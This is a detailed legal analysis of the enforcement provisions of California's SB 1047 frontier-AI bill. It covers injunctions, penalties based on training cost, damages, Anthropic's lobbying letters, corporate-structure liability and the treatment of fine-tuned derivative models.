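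Under the enrolled text, the Attorney General could have immediately asked a court to order the developer to fix the model, or to withdraw it until it was fixed. The Attorney General could have sought a penalty only if the missing safeguards amounted to an imminent risk. A developer that complied might have faced little more than the cost of repairs, lost sales and the state's legal costs, which the Attorney General could have recovered without showing harm.

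The two powers would also have started at different times. The enrolled text allowed penalties against developers only for violations on or after January 1, 2026. It did not delay injunctions, so the Attorney General could have sought them from January 1, 2025, when the law would have taken effect. The June version had placed more limits on early orders, barring deletion orders until 2026 and allowing shutdown orders before then only for an imminent threat.

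The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) described the August amendments as an effort to make the bill more palatable to the technology industry. That is fair for the change to penalties, but the change to injunctions gave the state more power. The founders of the Transparency Coalition missed this when they complained that the amended bill no longer allowed lawsuits over negligent practices before harm occurred.

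Anthropic (2024) described the result more accurately in its August 21 letter to Newsom. It wrote that the Attorney General kept broad authority to enforce the whole bill through injunctions, "including before any harm has occurred", and called this a possible route to overreach. LegiScan lists another amended version from the day after the letter, but the enrolled text kept this power.

Anthropic also called the new arrangement "substantially narrower" than the bill's earlier provisions for enforcement before harm. That is accurate for enforcement as a whole, because the threat of large penalties for breaches that caused no harm had gone, though it would not be accurate for injunctions alone.

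### How easily the state could get an injunction

Calvin presented the change to injunctions as a simplification. He said California courts already grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, which would mean the bill's old condition had mostly repeated the general law.

That probably understates the Attorney General's position, because California courts are more willing to grant a public body an injunction when the law it sues under specifically provides for one. The California Supreme Court set out the rule for preliminary injunctions in such cases, which apply until trial, in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a dispute over a waste disposal site. If the government will probably win the case, the court should presume that the potential harm to the public outweighs the potential harm to the defendant. If the defendant shows that the order would do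 it grave or irreparable harm, the judge must compare the actual harm on each side.

If a court had applied the same approach to SB 1047, the Attorney General could have enforced the procedural duties fairly easily but would have needed good evidence for a drastic order. A developer that had failed to publish its protocol could hardly have claimed that publishing it would cause grave harm, but one facing an order to withdraw its main product could easily have done so. The judge would then have had to look closely at how dangerous the model was.

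Deleting a model would have been the most drastic order. In its July 23 letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) objected that deletion could destroy an asset that had taken enormous time and resources to create. It proposed "full securing" instead, under which the developer would delete all but a few copies and store those under strict security. The Legislature did not adopt this proposal, but it stopped naming shutdown and deletion as remedies. A judge could still have ordered either, but the Attorney General would have had less support for requesting them.

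### The harm that would trigger a penalty

A violation that injured one person or damaged one person's property was enough for penalties, however small the loss. The condition for penalties did not mention "critical harm", the bill's term for the catastrophes that developers had to guard against, and the $500 million figure appeared only in the definition of that term.

Some readers of the bill took it to mean that, apart from breaches of the transparency rules, a developer was liable only if its model had caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Others pointed out that a developer could neglect its duty to prevent catastrophes even if none followed, and that a single death might then lead to a penalty. Defenders of the first reading replied that the developer must at least have been careless about harm on the scale of $500 million.

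The enrolled text supports the second reading, although the reply is also largely correct. The Attorney General would have had to prove a breach of the bill, and the main duties of care did concern critical harm. But the harm from the breach could be small.

For example, a developer might leave out safeguards against requests for help attacking industrial control systems, and a vandal might then use the model to break into a small dairy's controls and spoil $40,000 worth of milk. The loss is too small to be a critical harm, and one dairy is not critical infrastructure. Leaving out the safeguards would still be a breach, because it exposed power stations and water systems to the same kind of attack. Since the breach damaged property, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty, with a maximum based on the cost of training the model rather than the amount of damage.

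A small incident can reveal a weakness that could later cause a disaster, and enforcement before harm would have let the state penalise the developer without waiting for that disaster. But it also made the bill broader than its supporters implied when they described it as a law only about catastrophes.

The case would have been harder if the injury were unrelated to the catastrophic danger. Suppose a covered model controls a car that kills a pedestrian, and investigators then find that the developer's precautions against biological weapons were much worse than its rivals'. The Attorney General could prove a breach and a death, but the breach did not cause the death.

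Under a related limit in negligence law, a person who carelessly causes an injury is usually liable only if the injury came from the danger that made the act careless. Handing a child a loaded gun is careless because the child might shoot somebody. If the child instead drops the gun on a friend's toe, the friend will usually lose a claim based on the gun being loaded. A court might have limited SB 1047's penalties in the same way, but the text did not address the point.

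The enrolled text's requirement of a causal link would have removed the penalty for most procedural breaches. Under the July text, violating any developer duty could lead to a penalty based on the cost of training, even if the developer had only reported an incident late or failed to publish its prices. The bill's percentages were maximums, so judges could have set a low figure, but the possible penalty was large. Under the enrolled text, the Attorney General could usually have obtained only an injunction over a late report, because a late report would rarely have injured anybody.

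Some smaller penalties still required no harm. They applied to retaliation against whistleblowers in violation of the Labor Code, to computing cluster operators who failed to check their customers, and to auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke the auditing rules.

Penalties against developers also remained possible before harm if a violation was "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The bill did not define this phrase. The Attorney General could have argued that a publicly available model that gives exact instructions for attacking water systems is an imminent threat because anyone could use it at any time. The developer would have answered that a threat is imminent only when a particular attack is about to happen, such as when a group planning one has just stolen the model.

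The Attorney General's reading would have restored much of the power that the August amendments took away, since nearly every release that broke the ban on unreasonable risk would have qualified. The developer's reading seems better because the bill elsewhere used "unreasonable risk" for dangers too great to accept, and "imminent" would add little if it covered all of them.

### Anthropic's case for punishing outcomes

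Anthropic's July letter argued in detail against enforcement before harm. The company would not support the July version of the bill, under which the state could sue for large penalties "even if no actual harm has occurred". But it wrote that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risk, and it promised to support the bill if legislators made all the changes it requested.

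Anthropic argued that AI safety was not mature enough for the state to enforce best practices in advance. It wrote that such enforcement can make sense in a mature industry, where everybody knows what the best practices are. Anthropic's own policy was the first in the field, was less than a year old and had many ambiguities. The company thought that developers needed to experiment and revise their methods.

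Anthropic therefore thought the state might well require the wrong precautions. The officials writing guidance would have a broad and vague mandate in a fast-changing field, and they had no experience of building the most advanced models. If they misjudged which precautions worked, companies would waste effort on useless ones. The officials might also follow a political agenda. Anthropic warned that startups and independent developers could suffer as well as the largest companies.

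Anthropic argued that developers had specialised knowledge of their own systems and could change course faster than regulations could. It concluded that the state should let companies choose their precautions and hold them responsible for actual catastrophes. It added that this approach should appeal to people who doubted the danger, because they could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril".

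The claim about knowledge is the strongest part of the argument. The move from that claim to prescription by the state is weaker, because the July text did not tell developers which tests to run. Each developer would have written its own protocol and would only have had to consider official guidance. Still, a developer that knew the state could sue it would have given that guidance weight. The July standard of reasonable assurance also demanded more than a new science could easily provide.

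Developers' knowledge makes them best placed to find good precautions, but it does not ensure that they will pay for them. Anthropic accepted this and relied on the threat of liability to motivate them, so its argument depended on that threat being large and credible enough.

Anthropic condensed its alternative into three rules:

1. A company whose model cost more than $100 million to train would have to write and publish a safety and security protocol. The state would not prescribe or enforce the contents.
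2. Before harm, the state would enforce only honesty and transparency. It would check that companies published their protocols and did not misrepresent how they followed them.
3. After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if its protocol fell short of best practices or relevant standards in a way that materially contributed to the event. This would apply even if somebody else had partly brought the catastrophe about.

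The third rule would not have solved the problem Anthropic first raised. A court would still have had to compare the developer's protocol with best practices, which might have been just as unsettled after an early catastrophe. The court would have known what went wrong, but a developer choosing its precautions in advance would have had no clearer idea of what the law expected than under the bill Anthropic opposed.

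The detailed changes in the letter also allowed more action before harm than the second rule suggested. The state could have sued a company that failed to develop, publish or implement a protocol, or that made materially false statements about one. It could also have acted against "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety". Anthropic mainly wanted to keep officials from judging whether a protocol was good enough until a disaster had happened.

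### What Anthropic obtained

Anthropic wrote in August that the amended bill was about halfway between its proposal and the original bill. A comparison of the company's main July requests with the enrolled text supports that description.

| Anthropic's request in July | Result in the enrolled text |
|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly adopted: penalties against developers required harm or imminent risk, but injunctions covered every duty |
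| Consider the quality of the protocol when judging reasonable care after a catastrophe | Adopted, but without the limit to catastrophes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, with some of its powers moved to another agency |
| Remove the rules on uniform pricing | Adopted |
| Replace filing of the protocol with publication of a redacted version | Adopted, with a copy for the Attorney General |
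| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Stop requiring developers to specify every test before training | Adopted |
| Count a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater | Partly adopted: the $10 million figure only |
| Remove the whistleblower rules for contractors | Partly adopted: lighter duties for contractors |
| Remove the customer checks for operators of computing clusters | Rejected |
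| Extend the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days | Rejected |

SB 1047 would have added little to the penalties for lying about a protocol, which is surprising because this was where Anthropic most wanted enforcement before harm. The enrolled text prohibited false or materially misleading statements about a protocol only if they also violated another state law. The penalty based on training cost would not have applied unless the statement caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The Attorney General could still have sought an injunction or relied on the other law, and Calvin noted that existing law on false documents already applied to the annual compliance statements.

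Anthropic's remaining worries in August were mostly about how officials would use their powers. It expected the bill's burdens to be manageable if the executive branch acted judiciously, and urged the state not to use the bill for unrelated goals. It also blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition, saying they had underrated the importance of avoiding needless burdens until very late.

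### The end of the Frontier Model Division

The Frontier Model Division would have been the state's specialist office for the largest models. Under the July text, it would have reviewed developers' annual certifications and published summaries of them, published anonymised incident reports, issued safety guidance, and charged fees to cover its costs. It would also have advised the Attorney General on potential violations. That advice was important to enforcement before harm, because the state's lawyers would have needed help judging whether a protocol was inadequate when no accident had exposed its faults.

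In a spring analysis, Senate Judiciary Committee staff had suggested that Wiener might strengthen the roles of the Division and the Attorney General, and had stressed the need to build up the Division's resources. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, proposed that the Division audit developers itself or certify outside auditors to do it.

Anthropic took the opposite view, arguing that the Division was there to support enforcement before harm, so legislators would no longer need it if they narrowed that enforcement. The August amendments removed the Division from the bill. According to Calvin, this answered concerns about excessive institutional overhead, and the Division's three most important tasks went to the existing Government Operations Agency: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance, and making rules for auditors. The Board of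 Frontier Models, which would have supervised the Division, remained and grew from five members to nine, with added expertise in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety.

Calvin's list did not include advising the Attorney General. Developers would have sent their reports directly to the Attorney General, whose lawyers might have had to hire experts to understand them. The state would therefore have gained the power to seek an injunction before harm occurred while losing the office best suited to judge when one was necessary. This could have reduced the risk of overreach that worried Anthropic, because the Attorney General would have found such cases difficult to prepare.

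However, abolishing the Frontier Model Division strengthened the state's power over audits. The Division could only have issued guidance on how to conduct them, whereas the Government Operations Agency could have made binding regulations for auditors. Anthropic listed this among the ways enforcement before harm might survive, although developers would not have had to adopt an auditor's recommendations.

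### Whether the state should wait for harm

Critics of Anthropic's proposal replied that punishment after a catastrophe comes too late. A court can order compensation for a utility whose pumping station was damaged, but not for the people who died in a pandemic. Trial and error works well when errors are small, but the bill concerned errors that could kill thousands. Governments often act before harm occurs. A health inspector can close a dirty restaurant before any customer falls ill, and a driver can lose a licence for drunk driving without hitting anybody.

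Anthropic had a partial answer to these comparisons. Inspectors know what a clean kitchen looks like, and Anthropic acknowledged in its August letter that prescriptive rules often work in mature industries such as aerospace and cars. But the same letter weakened the case for waiting. Anthropic thought that serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years, and that best practices might be established well enough for prescriptive rules in as little as two to three. On those estimates, the first catastrophe could have happened before the state knew what to require.

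The critics also argued that a company cannot pay for a large enough disaster. Suppose a developer is worth $20 billion, its model has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, and a precaution that removes this risk costs $500 million. The expected damage is $2 billion, so the precaution is well worth taking for society. But the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $200 million. If it considers only its own money, it will skip the precaution.

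This objection is weaker for smaller disasters. The same developer could pay in full for the $700 million attack on the water utilities, so the threat of liability would give it a reason to prevent such an attack. If moderate disasters came before extreme ones, companies might learn from them in time. The case for relying on liability alone is much weaker if the first disaster could be an extreme one. Anthropic did not explain in its July letter how its proposal would handle a loss that no developer could cover. In August, it mentioned insurance regulation and private regulators as other ways to create incentives. It also warned that transparency alone might let companies publish very weak plans and face nothing worse than public disapproval.

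The enrolled text addressed the objection about timing better than Anthropic's proposal did, because the Attorney General could have asked a judge to stop a dangerous release. It did less to deter a developer from skipping safeguards in the hope that nobody would notice. Suppose safeguards cost $3 million and the state has a 20% chance of discovering that they are missing. If the state could only order the developer to install them, skipping them would have an expected cost of $600,000, leaving aside lost sales, legal costs and the possibility of a real attack. If the state could also impose a $20 million penalty, the expected cost would rise to $4.6 million, more than the cost of installing the safeguards from the start.

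## Penalties tied to training cost, damages and other remedies

Section 22606 of SB 1047's enrolled text capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and the penalty for any later violation at 30%. For a model that took $200 million of computing to train, a court could have imposed at most $20 million for a first violation. These penalties applied only to violations that had caused harm or amounted to an imminent risk. The bill gave judges no criteria for choosing a figure below the cap.

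The penalty clause, like the coverage test, based training cost on the average market price of cloud computing at the time of training. But it did not mention the developer's own estimate of that price, so a court could have estimated it independently.

### The size of the penalty

| Market cost of training | Maximum for a first violation | As a share of $500 million | Maximum for a later violation | As a share of $500 million |
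|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | 2% | $30 million | 6% |
| $500 million | $50 million | 10% | $150 million | 30% |
| $1 billion | $100 million | 20% | $300 million | 60% |

The bill's definition of critical harm set a damage threshold of $500 million. For the cheapest covered models, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been only about 2% of that amount. Inflation would not have changed this, because the $100 million training-cost threshold and the $500 million damage threshold would both have risen with the same price index from 2026. A training run would have had to cost $5 billion for the first-violation cap to reach $500 million.

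Developers rarely publish what they spend on training, so outsiders estimate it. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* put the computing for OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and for Google's Gemini Ultra at $191 million. Ten percent of those sums is $7.8 million and $19.1 million, although the bill would probably not have covered either model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in June 2024 that the most advanced models of the time used about a tenth of the computing needed for coverage. Ben Cottier and colleagues projected in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if spending kept growing at the same rate. On that projection, training costs would have reached the level in the bottom row of the table within about two years of the law taking effect.

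The table assumes a single violation, but one release could have involved several. A developer might skip the required assessment, leave out safeguards and then release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If each failure contributed to the harm and counted separately, the caps would have been 10%, 30% and 30%, or $700 million in total for a $1 billion model. The developer would have replied that "subsequent violation" means one committed after a court has already penalised an earlier one, which is how rules for repeat offenders often work. The enrolled text did not settle this. However, it set an overall limit on penalties for related violations by auditors and computing cluster operators but not by developers, which helps the Attorney General's argument that each failure counts separately.

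### The earlier formula

The March version of the bill, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, and the April 16 text both based the penalty on the developer's own cost of developing the model, excluding labor. By July 3, legislators had switched to the market price of the computing. The Assembly committee's June analysis still gave the old formula, in nearly the same words as the Senate committee's, so some accounts of the bill may repeat it.

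The change could have raised or lowered the penalty. For example, a developer might have spent $300 million running its own chips for the final training run, $150 million on smaller trial runs and $100 million on data. At cloud prices, the final run alone would have cost $500 million. Under the old formula, the maximum first penalty would have been $55 million, or 10 percent of the developer's $550 million total. Under the new one, it would have been $50 million, assuming that "used to train the covered model" excluded the trial runs. If the trial runs and data had cost only $100 million together, the old maximum would have been $40 million, and the change would have raised it by $10 million.

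The new formula was harder to manipulate. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, welcomed it as a way to avoid "Hollywood Accounting", film studios' practice of arranging their books so that a successful film appears to make no profit. A developer might have charged its data purchases to another project under the April text. It could still have argued about the number of operations and which cloud prices to average under the final text, but those disputes are narrower.

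In April, CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's publication, called the penalties "excessively harsh", citing the 10% formula, possible deletion of the model and criminal liability for perjury. The complaint was partly reasonable at the time, because the bill then allowed penalties even if no harm had occurred. It is much harder to defend for a catastrophe, because a $10 million penalty would not be harsh for a company whose carelessness had contributed to $500 million of damage.

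### What training cost measures

Training cost is a poor guide to a company's ability to pay. Suppose two companies each train a model for $150 million. One has annual revenue of $100 billion and the other $200 million. Both would have faced a maximum penalty of $15 million for a first violation, which is 0.015% of the larger company's revenue and 7.5% of the smaller one's. The European Union's AI Act instead ties its largest fines for developers of general-purpose models to worldwide revenue. These fines can reach 3%, which would be $3 billion for the larger company.

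Training cost makes more sense as a measure of danger if you accept the bill's assumption that dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models. A model that cost more to train would then be more dangerous, and its developer would have more reason to be careful. But the danger also depends on the model's safeguards and on who can use it, and neither affected the cap.

The cap did not depend on the harm either. If a vandal used a model that cost $200 million to train to spoil $40,000 worth of milk, and an intruder used the same model to do $700 million of damage to water utilities, the developer's maximum first penalty would have been $20 million in both cases. That is 500 times the dairy's loss and less than 3% of the utilities' loss.

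The penalty also had no connection to what a developer gained by breaking the rules. In the earlier example, additional testing cost $3 million and delayed the release, which cost another $50 million in sales. Even if a $20 million penalty had been certain, paying it would have been cheaper than losing $53 million by doing the tests.

The formula had practical advantages. A developer could have estimated its possible penalty before training began, and the Attorney General could have sought a large penalty without proving the exact size of any loss. The cap would also have grown as developers spent more on computing, unlike the fixed sums in later statutes.

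### When computing gets cheaper

The bill based the penalty on the price of computing at the time of training, so a later fall in that price would have reduced the penalty for a new model of the same size but not for an existing one.

Suppose three developers each train a model with 2×10^26 operations, a few years apart. The first pays $1 per 10^18 operations, so its run costs $200 million and the maximum first penalty is $20 million. The second pays 60 cents, so its run costs $120 million and the maximum is $12 million. The third pays 50 cents, so its run costs exactly $100 million. That is not above the threshold, so the bill does not cover the model and there is no penalty. The third model could easily be the most capable, since developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of computing.

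In 2024, Mowshowitz cited a rough calculation by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100s, an older chip. At $110 million, the bill would have covered a model trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations, and the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been about $11 million. At $70 million, the model's developer would have had no duties under the bill. Mowshowitz expected the price to fall below $100 million that year and thought the change to the definition had severely weakened the bill.

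Spending by the largest developers might have grown even as computing prices fell. If the price of computing halves and a developer uses four times as much of it, the cost of training doubles, and so does the cap on the penalty. The cap would have risen when developers spent more on each new model, but not when the same spending produced a more capable one.

### The base for a fine-tuned model

The enrolled text left the penalty unclear when a company made a covered model by fine-tuning another company's model. Suppose one company spends $400 million training a model, and a second spends $30 million fine-tuning it, with enough computing to create a new covered model. If the second company then breaks the law and causes harm, its penalty would depend on the computing "used to train the covered model", which could mean the fine-tuning alone or the original training as well.

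| Reading | Base | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for a later violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | $30 million | $3 million | $9 million |
| Original training and fine-tuning | $430 million | $43 million | $129 million |

The definition of "developer" supports the narrower reading. It treated a company that did enough fine-tuning as having performed the "initial training" of a covered model, so the computing for that training would be what the company itself used. The Attorney General could have answered that the fine-tuned model would not exist without the original training and got most of its abilities from it.

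The narrower reading seems better. Under the broader one, the second company's first penalty could have exceeded everything it had spent on the model, and the company might not have known what the original training cost. Courts also tend to resolve doubts about a penalty in favour of whoever has to pay it. But the narrower reading would have made the penalty very small for the cheapest models in this category. A company that spent just over $10 million on fine-tuning could have faced little more than $1 million for a first violation, or 0.2% of $500 million.

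### Damages without a named recipient

Section 22606 also let the Attorney General recover uncapped "monetary damages". Until July, the bill described these as damages "to persons aggrieved", meaning people harmed by the violation. The July 3 text dropped that phrase and listed damages among what the Attorney General and Labor Commissioner were entitled to recover. The enrolled text kept that entitlement for the Attorney General alone. It directed penalties to a state enforcement fund but had no such provision for damages.

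On a narrow reading, the Attorney General could have recovered only the state's own losses, which after the attack on the water utilities might have included the cost of sending emergency crews and repairing state property. On a wider reading, the Attorney General could have sued for the victims' losses and passed the money on to them. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the August version by supporters of the bill, described the damages as a way to "redress harms caused by violations". That fits the wider reading better, but a court would have given more weight to the words of the statute and to the Legislature's removal of "persons aggrieved".

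If the state had spent $15 million on the emergency and the utilities had lost $700 million, the Attorney General could have claimed $15 million on the narrow reading and up to $715 million on the wider one. The wider reading would also have risked making the developer pay twice for the same losses, because the bill preserved the utilities' own right to sue in negligence. A court would have had to subtract what the utilities received in one case from what they could recover in the other.

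The Attorney General could also have recovered legal fees. In American courts, each side normally pays its own lawyers unless a statute or contract provides otherwise. The bill listed fees only among the Attorney General's remedies, so it gave a developer that won its case no right to recover them. For a large developer, the fees would have been small compared with the damages. They would have mattered more to the state, which would have had to pay expert witnesses to explain what a careful developer should have done.

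### Punitive damages

The enrolled text referred to California's general rule on punitive damages, section 3294(a) of the Civil Code. That rule lets a plaintiff recover them in addition to actual damages by proving with "clear and convincing" evidence that the defendant was guilty of oppression, fraud or malice. This is a higher standard than in most civil claims, where the plaintiff only has to show that something is more likely true than not.

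Malice covers both intent to injure and despicable conduct by someone who knows of a danger to other people and deliberately disregards it. Carelessness alone is not enough, so the Attorney General could have proved a breach of reasonable care and still failed to obtain punitive damages.

In the water utility case, the developer's testers might have missed the model's ability to plan the attack because they ran too few tests. That could be negligent, but it is not malicious. The result would probably be different if the testers had found the ability and told the chief executive that the model gave working instructions, and the company had released it anyway to beat a rival.

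A California appeals court upheld punitive damages for a similar decision in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). A Ford Pinto had burst into flames after another car struck it from behind. The jury heard evidence that Ford's managers knew the fuel system was dangerous and decided against inexpensive repairs. It awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to $3.5 million.

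Under section 3294(b), a company is liable for punitive damages over an employee's misconduct only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the wrongdoing, authorised or approved it, or knowingly employed an unfit person. SB 1047 cited only subdivision (a), but subdivision (b) would probably have applied too, because it limits damages awarded under (a).

The annual compliance statement might have made this easier to prove, because a senior officer would have had to sign its assessment of the model's risks. If a developer had released a model despite an alarming assessment, the statement could have shown that the officer knew of the danger. An honest statement that led to more precautions would have helped the developer.

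The bill set no dollar limit on punitive damages, but the federal Constitution roughly limits them. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensatory damages, and that an equal amount might be the limit when compensatory damages are already substantial. For a $700 million loss, that suggests punitive damages of up to about $700 million in many cases. Punitive damages are added to actual damages, so the amount the Attorney General could obtain would have depended on whose losses the state could claim.

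### Auditors and cluster operators

The July text had applied the training-cost formula to operators of computing clusters as well as developers. A cloud company that failed to check the identity of a customer training a $500 million model could have faced a first penalty of up to $50 million. For operators, the enrolled text replaced the formula with maximums of $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for each later one and $10 million in total for related violations. At those rates, an operator would have reached the $10 million limit after about a hundred related violations.

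Cluster operators neither designed the models nor controlled how developers tested them, which is a good reason for a lower penalty. But $50,000 is small compared with the revenue from a customer renting $500 million worth of computing. The penalty would have given operators little financial reason to ask customers difficult questions, although they also risked an injunction and damage to their reputations.

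The August amendments applied the same limits to auditors, but with a drafting error. Calvin described the new penalties as being for auditors who knowingly misrepresented something important in their reports. The enrolled text prohibited this in paragraph (7) of section 22603(e), but the penalty clause cited paragraph (6), which required developers to publish the audit. The error probably would not have protected a dishonest auditor, because another part of the clause covered intentional or reckless violations of the other auditing rules, which would include a knowing misrepresentation.

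The clause that set penalties for auditors was also badly worded. It set the $50,000 limit for "a first violation of Section 22604", which contained only the duties of cluster operators. The Legislature presumably meant the limit to apply to an auditor's first violation too, as the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* assumed.

### Contracts that shifted the liability

By July, legislators had added a rule to stop developers from passing their liability to customers through terms of service. It would have voided any contract term that sought to waive liability for a violation of the bill, block or burden enforcement of that liability, or shift it to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. This included standard terms that a customer could only accept or refuse.

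For example, a developer's terms might require each business customer to reimburse any penalty or damages arising from the customer's use of the model. If a hospital used the model for scheduling and an intruder gained access to the model through the hospital's account, the developer could not have used that term to make the hospital pay for the developer's own violation. The developer could still have sued the hospital for negligence, because that claim would not have depended on the void term.

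The rule applied only to liability under SB 1047, so it did not expressly cancel terms that limited an ordinary negligence claim. It also did not appear to prohibit insurance, because insurers take on losses in exchange for premiums, not access to a model. California already bars companies from insuring against punitive damages.

### Companies within the same group

A company can also limit its liability by putting the risky business in a subsidiary with little money. The law normally treats a parent company and its subsidiary as separate, so a creditor of the subsidiary cannot collect from the parent. Courts make exceptions when the subsidiary has no real independence and respecting the separation would be unfair, but this is often hard to prove.

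SB 1047 required courts to disregard the separation, as far as other law allowed, if they found two things:

1. In developing their corporate structure, the affiliated companies took steps to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability".
2. As a result, the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties, damages or an injunction.

The affiliated companies would then have been jointly and severally liable, meaning that the state could collect the full amount from any of them.

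Suppose a company with $30 billion in assets sets up a subsidiary to train and release a covered model. The subsidiary rents its chips from the parent, pays the parent nearly all its revenue in licence fees and keeps $5 million in the bank. According to an internal memo, this arrangement will protect the group if the model causes a disaster. After the attack on the water utilities, a court orders the subsidiary to pay $20 million in penalties and $700 million in damages. Both conditions are met, so the parent has to pay whatever the subsidiary can't.

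The parent would not be liable if the subsidiary had $3 billion of its own, because the subsidiary could pay and the corporate structure would not block recovery. The parent could also avoid liability if it had created the subsidiary for a genuine business reason, such as bringing in outside investors, even if the subsidiary later ran out of money. The law firm Pillsbury's (2024) client summary of this provision left out both conditions, which made the rule look much harsher than it was.

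Legislators changed the provision several times. The April amendments appear to have removed a general rule that made all defendants jointly liable for penalties. Earlier versions required an attempt to avoid liability and a failure of recovery, but by July the text also required the attempt to be the cause of the failure. The enrolled text added damages to the remedies that the corporate structure might frustrate. Without that addition, a parent company could have left its subsidiary just enough money to pay the penalty and argued that recovery had not failed, even if hundreds of millions of dollars in damages remained unpaid.

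### The strongest deterrent after a catastrophe

Damages would have mattered most after a catastrophe because they grow with the harm. In the water utility case, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $20 million for a model that cost $200 million to train, while full compensation would have been $700 million. Punitive damages could have doubled that amount if the developer had knowingly ignored the danger. Even if the Attorney General had treated the developer's conduct as several violations, the penalty would probably have been much smaller than the loss.

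Most of this pressure would have come from existing law. The utilities could have sued for negligence without SB 1047, and it was unclear whether the Attorney General could have recovered their losses under the bill. The bill would still have helped them indirectly, because the protocols and audit reports it required the developer to publish could have been evidence of what the developer knew and failed to do.

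An injunction could sometimes have been more expensive than damages. If the model earned $300 million a month, taking it off the market for four months would have cost the developer $1.2 billion in revenue. But after a disaster of this kind, pressure from customers, insurers and the federal government might have forced the developer to withdraw the model anyway. A court order would then have added less to the developer's expected losses.

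Damages would still have deterred too little when the possible loss was more than the developer could pay. The rule on affiliated companies could have raised the amount at stake if the developer belonged to a much richer group that had structured itself to shield its wealth from liability. The rule would not have helped with an independent developer, which had no parent company to pay the rest.

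## Harm done by others with a developer's model, and the open-source objection

In most of the catastrophes SB 1047 aimed to prevent, the culprit would have been someone outside the company that trained the model, such as a terrorist or a criminal gang. The Attorney General would have had to prove that the developer had broken a duty of its own, usually by failing to take reasonable care or by releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, because the bill did not make developers liable for the culprit's crime. But a developer could not have avoided liability just because someone else carried out the attack.

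The California Chamber of Commerce objected in principle to holding developers liable for harm that others do with their models. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in June 2024, it argued that liability should rest "with the user who intended to do harm". Under the bill, that user would still have faced prison and lawsuits. The practical problem with the Chamber's rule is that a user who does hundreds of millions of dollars of damage can rarely pay for it, and may be dead or abroad.

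### Copies and modified copies

The enrolled text extended the developer's responsibility to four kinds of "covered model derivative":

1. An unmodified copy of the model.
2. A copy that somebody had changed by means other than fine-tuning.
3. A copy that somebody had fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations.
4. A copy combined with other software.

The duties to protect derivatives against intruders and report safety incidents affecting them covered only derivatives that the developer controlled. But the developer also had to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk and take reasonable care to prevent it, even if other people would make and run them. The duty to make a model's actions traceable also covered derivatives, regardless of who controlled them.

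The spring version had exempted derivatives from most of the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noticed that a company could therefore train a model, copy it to other machines and claim that the copy was exempt. Its June amendments closed this loophole by making developers responsible for both the model and its derivatives.

The August amendments then opened a smaller gap by limiting the third item in the definition of a derivative to fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million. On a strict reading, a copy fine-tuned for $5,000 was not a derivative, so the original developer would have been responsible for other people's large changes but not their small ones. A court would probably have avoided this result, because the copy's training had still taken more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, which made it a covered model in its own right.

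### From "enabled" to "materially enabled"

The July text defined critical harm as harm that a model "caused or enabled". A model can enable a crime trivially, for instance by correcting the spelling in a gang's emails. In August, legislators changed the wording to "caused or materially enabled" and added the exclusion for harm to which the developer's own conduct had not materially contributed.

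The final text did not define "materially". A court would probably have looked to California's standard jury instructions on causation, which require the defendant's conduct to have been a "substantial factor" in the harm. A substantial factor has to be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. Conduct generally isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

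Calvin, of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explained the change using the example of a bad actor who modifies a safe model to make it highly dangerous. The developer would not be liable if that person could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch and the developer's model didn't help. Calvin presented this as a clarification because he thought ordinary tort law would lead to the same result.

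The April text had made a similar comparison, covering only catastrophes that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. The Assembly committee removed this test in June because it could excuse too much. For example, if an autonomous robot stabbed several people, its maker could have argued that anybody can do the same with a knife. The August wording restored part of the comparison by making the model's contribution to the harm relevant.

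The rule on combined software worked in the same way. If a gang wrote its own program for attacking hospitals and used a covered model in it only to translate the menus, the harm would not have counted, because the model added nothing to the program's ability to do damage. The harm would probably have counted if the model had found the weaknesses that the program exploited.

### When a fine-tuner became the developer

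A company that did enough fine-tuning became the developer of a new covered model, with all of a developer's duties. According to Brookings, the May 16 version set no threshold for this, so one company could alter another's model indefinitely without taking over any liability. The June amendments added the threshold of 3×10^25 operations, and the August amendments added the $10 million condition.

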